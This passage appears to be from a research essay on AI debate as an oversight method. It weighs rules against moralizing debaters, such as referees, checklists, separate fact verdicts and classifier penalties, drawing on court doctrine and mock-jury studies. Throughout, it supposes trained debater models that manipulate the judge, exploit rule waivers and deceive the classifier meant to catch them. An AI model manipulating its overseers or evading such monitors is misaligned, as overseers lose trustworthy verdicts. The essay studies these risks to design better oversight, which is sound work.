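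Swapping the speaking order takes twice as much work and may not make verdicts much more accurate. Suppose order alone explains why judges in the detective-story experiment were right 63% of the time in one order and 41% in the other, and the overseer accepts a verdict only when two judges, one for each order, agree. They would agree on 48% of questions and be right in 54% of those cases. In training, the overseer could average the two rewards instead of discarding the disagreements, but a model could still learn one moral tactic for opening the debate and another for closing it.

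Simultaneous turns also remove the advantage of speaking second, but they weaken exposure. A debater cannot quote a line it has not seen, so both sides have a reason to save their harshest accusations for the final round. Liu and colleagues barred new evidence from the closing speeches of their detective-story debates, and an overseer could likewise bar new moral accusations. A debater might get around this by making a mild accusation early and a harsher version of it at the end.

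A guaranteed rebuttal gives each side a chance to answer before the verdict. Rebuttals helped the weaker judge in DeepMind's experiment, although the solver also used them to attack the critic. American courts have struggled with lawyers who use rebuttal to attack their opponents.

#### The invited response

At the trial reviewed in *United States v. Young* (Supreme Court of the United States, 1985), prosecutors accused Billy Young, an oil company manager, of selling cheap fuel oil to a refinery as crude. His lawyer told the jury that the prosecution had tried to "poison your minds unfairly" and that only Young had acted with honour and integrity. Instead of objecting, the prosecutor gave a personal opinion that Young had committed fraud, and suggested that jurors who acquitted him for his honour and integrity would not be doing their job. The jury convicted Young on all but the most serious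 charge.

An appeals court ordered a new trial. The Department of Justice argued in its brief, *United States of America, Petitioner v. Billy G. Young* (1983), that a prosecutor's right to answer provocation was consistent with a fair trial. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand, but held that both lawyers had broken the rules and that the prosecutor should have asked the judge to correct the defence lawyer.

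Under the "invited response" doctrine, an appeals court considers what provoked an improper reply and whether the reply unfairly influenced the jury. It will not overturn a conviction over a reply that did no more than "right the scale". The Supreme Court decided that this prosecutor had gone further, but the evidence against Young was overwhelming and the jury had still judged it fairly. In *United States v. Velazquez* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that prosecutors may not use improper tactics even in reply.

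A lawyer may care about a reprimand from the Supreme Court even if the conviction stands, but a model in training responds to its reward. If an overseer condemns a reply that answers moralizing with moralizing but still lets it win, the model will learn to reply that way.

If the overseer in the original game deducts 0.05 from the reward of any debater who moralizes, the honest debater no longer gains by replying in kind, and the dishonest one moralizes only when the recognition rate is below 0.4. If the overseer excuses provoked replies by waiving the deduction for whoever moralizes second, both debaters moralize whenever the recognition rate is below 0.2, as they did without the rule. A debater could also exploit the waiver by treating any moral argument as a provocation.

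The Supreme Court preferred judges to correct lawyers promptly. The judge in an AI debate usually just reads and votes, so an overseer would have to add a referee to make corrections. A referee could save the honest debater the words it now uses on the accusation. But the Court also advised caution about interrupting lawyers' arguments, and a referee's correction could make the judge think that the overseer wants the other side to win.

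#### Length limits

Word limits kept DeepMind's critic from winning through length alone, but exposing a short moralizing line usually takes more words than writing it. An overseer could leave quotations from the opponent out of the word count, so that a debater could show the judge the offending line without using up its own words. The exemption would need its own limit, or debaters would pad their speeches with quotations. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes finding a less restrictive way to balance the game as an essential next step.

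### Removing a speech or telling the judge to ignore it

Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. A similar test could work for moralizing because a referee would judge what each statement contributes instead of banning a subject. The referee could remove the line about decent people not haggling, which adds almost nothing to the case for the bus, and keep the argument that the vans may not carry wheelchairs.

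Jurors have often heard inadmissible evidence by the time a judge rules on it and tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with a total of 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not fully remove the effect.

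Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, argues that such instructions probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than others. Many lawyers and psychologists conclude that they are useless. He lists 33 studies of mock jurors with very mixed results. In one from 1959, jurors awarded more money when told to ignore the defendant's insurance. In another, jurors disregarded an illegal recording more consistently if they learned that it was unreliable than if they learned only that the police had obtained it illegally. In a third, jurors disregarded inadmissible evidence only when they had reason to suspect the motives for introducing it.

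People may find it easier to ignore something when they understand how it could mislead them. A referee who doesn't remove anything from the debate should therefore tell the judge that the line about decent people is not evidence about waiting times, rather than just saying that it broke a rule.

The finding about motives also supports having an opponent expose the moralizing. The debater for the vans could say, "My opponent is talking about decency because the ridership records are against it." At a trial, the other side's lawyer can make such a remark, but Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) point out in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* that the judge could not, because judges must appear impartial.

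Sandberg and colleagues tested this remark alongside three other measures. Their 322 mock jurors read about a bar shooting that might have been self-defence, and learned of the defendant's old conviction, which they were supposed to ignore. Some read a speech in which the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak. The other measures were giving jurors a substantive reason to ignore the conviction, asking them to commit in advance to ignoring such evidence, and asking them to advise future jurors on how to do so. No measure had a significant effect alone, but jurors who received all four had a 60% chance of voting not guilty, compared with 48% for those who received none.

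The second experiment was less convincing. Among 624 new participants, the odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high after the judge's instruction alone as after the instruction plus all four measures. This difference only just passed a one-sided significance test, and the four groups did not differ significantly overall. Mentioning the old conviction had not made jurors noticeably harsher, so there was little bias to remove. Jurors who received all four measures also convicted less often than those who never heard about the old conviction, so the measures may have made jurors more lenient rather than more accurate. An earlier article, *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*, describes a similar problem, in which jurors sometimes try so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they end up favouring the defendant.

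In *Moral Foundations and Prejudicial Evidence*, McCowan (2022) found that explaining moral bias to jurors did not help them disregard prejudicial evidence either. The instructions, tested in two experiments with 544 and 509 people, were based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people give different weight to values such as authority and purity. Jurors' own moral values affected how susceptible they were to such evidence. This is probably the closest mock-trial evidence on moralizing, and it suggests that warning a committed judge about her values will not make her set them aside.

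Speeches in an AI debate are written, so a referee can remove a sentence before the judge sees it. This is an advantage over a trial, where jurors may be told to ignore something they have already heard. If referees caught every moralizing line and removed nothing else, debaters would gain nothing by moralizing. But real referees would make mistakes, and debaters would flood them with objections to their opponents' best arguments. The overseer would also have to trust the referee to recognize moralizing.

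### Checklists for the judge

Liu and colleagues propose that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before voting. They did not test a checklist themselves, but they cite work in which checklists made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent. Consistency is not enough for an overseer, because a checklist could also lead every judge to the same mistake.

The New Jersey courts tried something similar in 2012, when they introduced a detailed jury instruction about eyewitnesses. It explained how memory works and listed signs of a badly run police line-up. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) tested the instruction with 335 mock jurors, who watched a murder trial that depended on one witness. In some versions the police ran the line-up well, and in others they made the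 mistakes the instruction describes.

With a short standard instruction, 26% of jurors convicted when the identification was strong and 23% when it was weak. With the New Jersey instruction, 12% and 9% did. Jurors became more sceptical of the witness but no better at telling strong identifications from weak ones, though they rated their understanding of the instruction at about 5.5 out of 6. Few jurors convicted under the New Jersey instruction, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement. But Papailiou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a different warning also made jurors sceptical of strong and weak identifications alike, and cut convictions on strong ones from 41% to 7%.

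A checklist that warns judges about moral appeals could likewise make them discount the wheelchair argument as heavily as the line about decent people. In a criminal trial, indiscriminate doubt helps the defendant because the prosecution has to prove its case. Neither side in an AI debate has that burden, so doubting all moral appeals would hurt whichever side had the better moral argument.

Longer training may work better. Papailiou and colleagues also describe an experiment with a 24-slide presentation on judging eyewitnesses. Jurors who saw it convicted 55% of the time when the identification was strong and 16% when it was weak, while those who received standard instructions convicted about 30% of the time in both cases. An overseer could give professional judges similar training, with examples of both moral arguments and moralizing.

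The judge should also have to fill in the checklist before voting, which would at least make it hard to forget. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a judge's warning about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions. Only 6.5% mentioned the warning when they summarized the judge's instructions, and a quarter did not remember it even when asked.

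For the bus debate, the form could include questions about which fact would defeat each moral claim, whether the other side has supplied that fact, and whether someone who accepts the value behind the claim could still vote the other way. These questions would direct the judge to the ramps on the vans and the waiting time, and would help her distinguish a moral argument from moralizing. But debaters would soon write speeches to fit the form. The debater for the bus might follow a correct number with moralizing: "Forty people ride after ten o'clock, and decent people do not haggle over forty neighbours."

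### Separate verdicts on facts and values

The overseer could ask the judge to answer the factual questions separately. She would first say how long passengers would wait for a van and what the service would cost, then say which service the town should choose. If the debaters' reward depended only on the factual answers, they would gain less from calling each other indecent.

When a defendant faces several charges, judges similarly tell jurors to consider the evidence on each one separately. Of the four experiments Sklansky lists on this instruction, one found it partly effective, one found that a more elaborate version reduced convictions, and two found no effect. These jurors were separating one charge from another, which may be easier than separating a fact from the feelings it provokes.

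Feelings about a party do seem to affect how people judge unrelated facts. According to *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like*, mock jurors who felt more negative about a defendant also interpreted unrelated evidence in the plaintiff's favour, such as evidence on whether a child with cystic fibrosis would face serious medical complications. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a judge who is angry with the council might also overestimate how long the vans would take.

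The judge should therefore give her factual verdict before she reads any moral speech, or the overseer should give the factual and moral questions to different judges. American courts already divide death-penalty trials this way, with one stage for guilt and another for the sentence.

Strictly separating the factual stage from the moral stage creates two problems. Someone has to choose the factual questions, and that choice depends on what people value. If nobody asks whether the vans have ramps, the argument about wheelchair access may lose before the moral stage begins. A debater could also bring moral language into the factual stage by calling every wait over ten minutes an "abandonment". The overseer can limit both problems by letting each side propose the same number of factual questions and requiring answers that someone could later measure, such as minutes or pounds.

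### Stating what would be lost

Another rule would require each debater to name the most important thing its answer gives up and who would bear the loss. The debater for the bus might have to write, "Keeping the bus costs the town 50% more than the vans would, and some disabled residents still cannot reach the stop." It could still add that decent people do not haggle, but only after making the comparison it calls indecent. Judges who would not have recognized that remark as moralizing might therefore give it less weight. In the game, a change of this kind would reduce the gain from unrecognized moralizing to 0.05.

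No experiment appears to have tested this duty in AI debate. Dan Simon's research, which Sklansky cites, offers some indirect support. It examines how people reinterpret evidence to fit the verdict they are moving towards. Asking them to consider seriously that the other side may have the better case can affect this tendency. A debater that describes the drawbacks of its own answer helps the judge consider that possibility.

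The rule could still favour one side when the judge regards one of the losses as sacred. It can sound noble to give up money for the nurses but heartless to give up a familiar bus to save money.

A debater could evade the duty by admitting only a trivial loss, such as "All we lose is a few pounds, and who would put a price on a neighbour?" The opponent should therefore have the right to add one missing loss to the statement. The opponent could exaggerate this loss, so the judge would need to see who wrote each part and what evidence supports it.

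### A compromise on the ballot

If the only choices are the bus and the vans, a debater risks nothing by making a six-month trial look immoral. An overseer could add the trial as a third choice. Both debaters would then have to compare it with their own answers, and the judge would not have to choose an extreme she doubts.

The effect depends on how the overseer rewards the debaters when the judge picks the compromise. Splitting the reward equally helps the side with the worse evidence. Suppose the dishonest debater would win 30% of plain debates, and half the judges who would have backed each side switch to the compromise. The dishonest debater then wins 15% of debates outright and receives half the reward in another 50%, for an average of 0.40, as much as it received from mutual moralizing in the original game. It would learn to praise moderation whenever its case was weak, even in disputes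 where the middle answer is false.

The trial makes sense for the bus because it would produce evidence about waiting times, but there is no sensible midpoint between two suspects when only one stole a necklace. The middle option should therefore appear only when it describes something people could do, and the overseer should write it before the debate so that neither side can tailor it.

Alternatively, the judge could choose the bus or the vans as usual and say separately whether a trial would be acceptable. If the second answer does not affect the reward, neither debater gains by distorting it, though a model might still attack the trial to win the main vote. The overseer would at least learn whether the debate had made compromise harder. Neither version is likely to win over a judge with a strong moral conviction.

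### Penalties from a classifier

An AI classifier, a model trained to label speeches, could flag moralizing. The overseer could show the flags to the judge or reduce the debater's reward.

Judges may ignore the flags. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on software that makes predictions about defendants, such as how likely they are to reoffend. The software had at most modest effects on courts' pretrial and sentencing decisions, and judges often overrode its recommendations. This is only a rough guide to how judges in AI debate would respond to flags. They may trust a flag more, or treat it as just another opinion.

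Deducting a penalty for moralizing from the debaters' reward does not require the judge's cooperation. It could also give the debaters a shared interest in restraint, which they lack in a zero-sum game. DeepMind enforced its word limit this way, but a program can count words far more reliably than it can identify moralizing.

The penalty must be fairly large when the classifier is unreliable. Suppose it flags 80% of moralizing speeches and 30% of plain ones. At a recognition rate of 0.3, the dishonest debater gains 0.075 by moralizing in the original game. Moralizing raises its chance of a flag by 50 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 0.15 to remove the gain. With a penalty of that size, a plain debater loses about 0.045 per debate to false flags.

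A sound moral argument would bring its speaker a larger penalty. If the classifier flags 60% of speeches that contain the wheelchair argument, the debater loses an average of 0.09 with the argument and 0.045 without it. It would drop the argument unless including it raised the chance of winning by more than 4.5 percentage points.

The overseer could flag fewer plain speeches by setting a higher threshold, but would then miss more moralizing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the equivalent choice in criminal justice normative, because nobody can settle it by measuring the software's performance. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many sound moral arguments to flag wrongly in order to catch moralizing. Debaters would learn to deceive the classifier as well as the judge, perhaps by moralizing calmly and leaving the demand unstated.

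### Who loses when the rules suppress moral language?

The main objection to policing moral language is that it favours whichever side has the weaker moral case. If the vans really cannot carry wheelchairs, a rule that limits both debaters to costs and ridership prevents only the vans' opponent from making its best argument.

In the log-odds model of the judge, the honest debater wins 70% of plain debates when the evidence is worth 0.85 in log-odds. Suppose moral considerations provide 0.65 of this and practical ones provide 0.20. If a ban removes every moral consideration, the honest debater wins only 55% of the time. In the earlier example, mutual moralizing halved the weight of the evidence, and the honest debater won 60% of the time. On these assumptions, a complete ban is better than unrestrained escalation only when practical considerations make up more than half of the honest side's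 case.

Legislatures try to avoid this by restricting personal attacks rather than moral claims. In the British House of Commons, a member may not accuse another of dishonourable motives in ordinary debate, but can make the charge in a formal motion that the House considers separately. The US Senate's Rule XIX forbids senators to attribute unworthy conduct or motives to one another.

Even a rule this narrow can suppress a relevant argument. In 2017 the Senate used Rule XIX to silence Elizabeth Warren while she was reading a letter by Coretta Scott King. The letter accused Jeff Sessions of using his office to intimidate Black voters. Sessions was a senator, but he was also the nominee for attorney general, so the Senate had to judge his conduct. Evidence that such rules improve legislators' decisions is hard to find.

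In AI debate, a similar rule could forbid debaters from calling people indecent for preferring the other answer. The debater for the bus could still argue that the vans would strand nurses or exclude wheelchair users. But if the rule also stopped debaters from questioning each other's motives, they couldn't suggest that an opponent is moralizing because its case is weak. Evidence from mock trials suggests that raising suspicion about motives can help people disregard prejudicial material. The rule should therefore forbid attacks on the character of the judge or the public, but let debaters question each other's tactics.

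Most of the other rules avoid the objection when nobody has to decide what counts as moralizing, though they can still disadvantage one side in other ways:

| Rule | Does someone have to identify moralizing? | Who could lose unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped turns | No | Neither side, on average |
| Simultaneous turns | No | The side that most needs to answer the latest speech |
| Guaranteed rebuttal | No | Neither side, if both have one |
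| Length limit | No | The side with the more complicated case |
| Separate factual and value verdicts | No, but someone must sort the questions | The side whose key fact nobody asks about |
| Stating what would be lost | No, if every speech must do it | The side whose losses sound shameful |
| Compromise on the ballot | No | The side with the better evidence, if a compromise splits the reward |
| Checklist | Yes, if it asks about moral appeals | The side with the better moral argument, if judges become sceptical of them all |
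| Removal or instruction to disregard | Yes | The side with the better moral argument |
| Classifier penalty | Yes | The side with the better moral argument |

The duty to state losses looks the most promising, because it applies to moral and practical arguments alike. The debater for the vans must admit that some passengers may wait longer, just as the debater for the bus must admit the extra cost. This duty needs a guaranteed rebuttal so that the opponent can correct a misleading admission. Neither rule would stop a debater from moralizing, but together they would give the judge something specific to compare. An overseer could test the rules by having judges read debates written with and without them, including some in which the better answer depends mainly on a moral argument.
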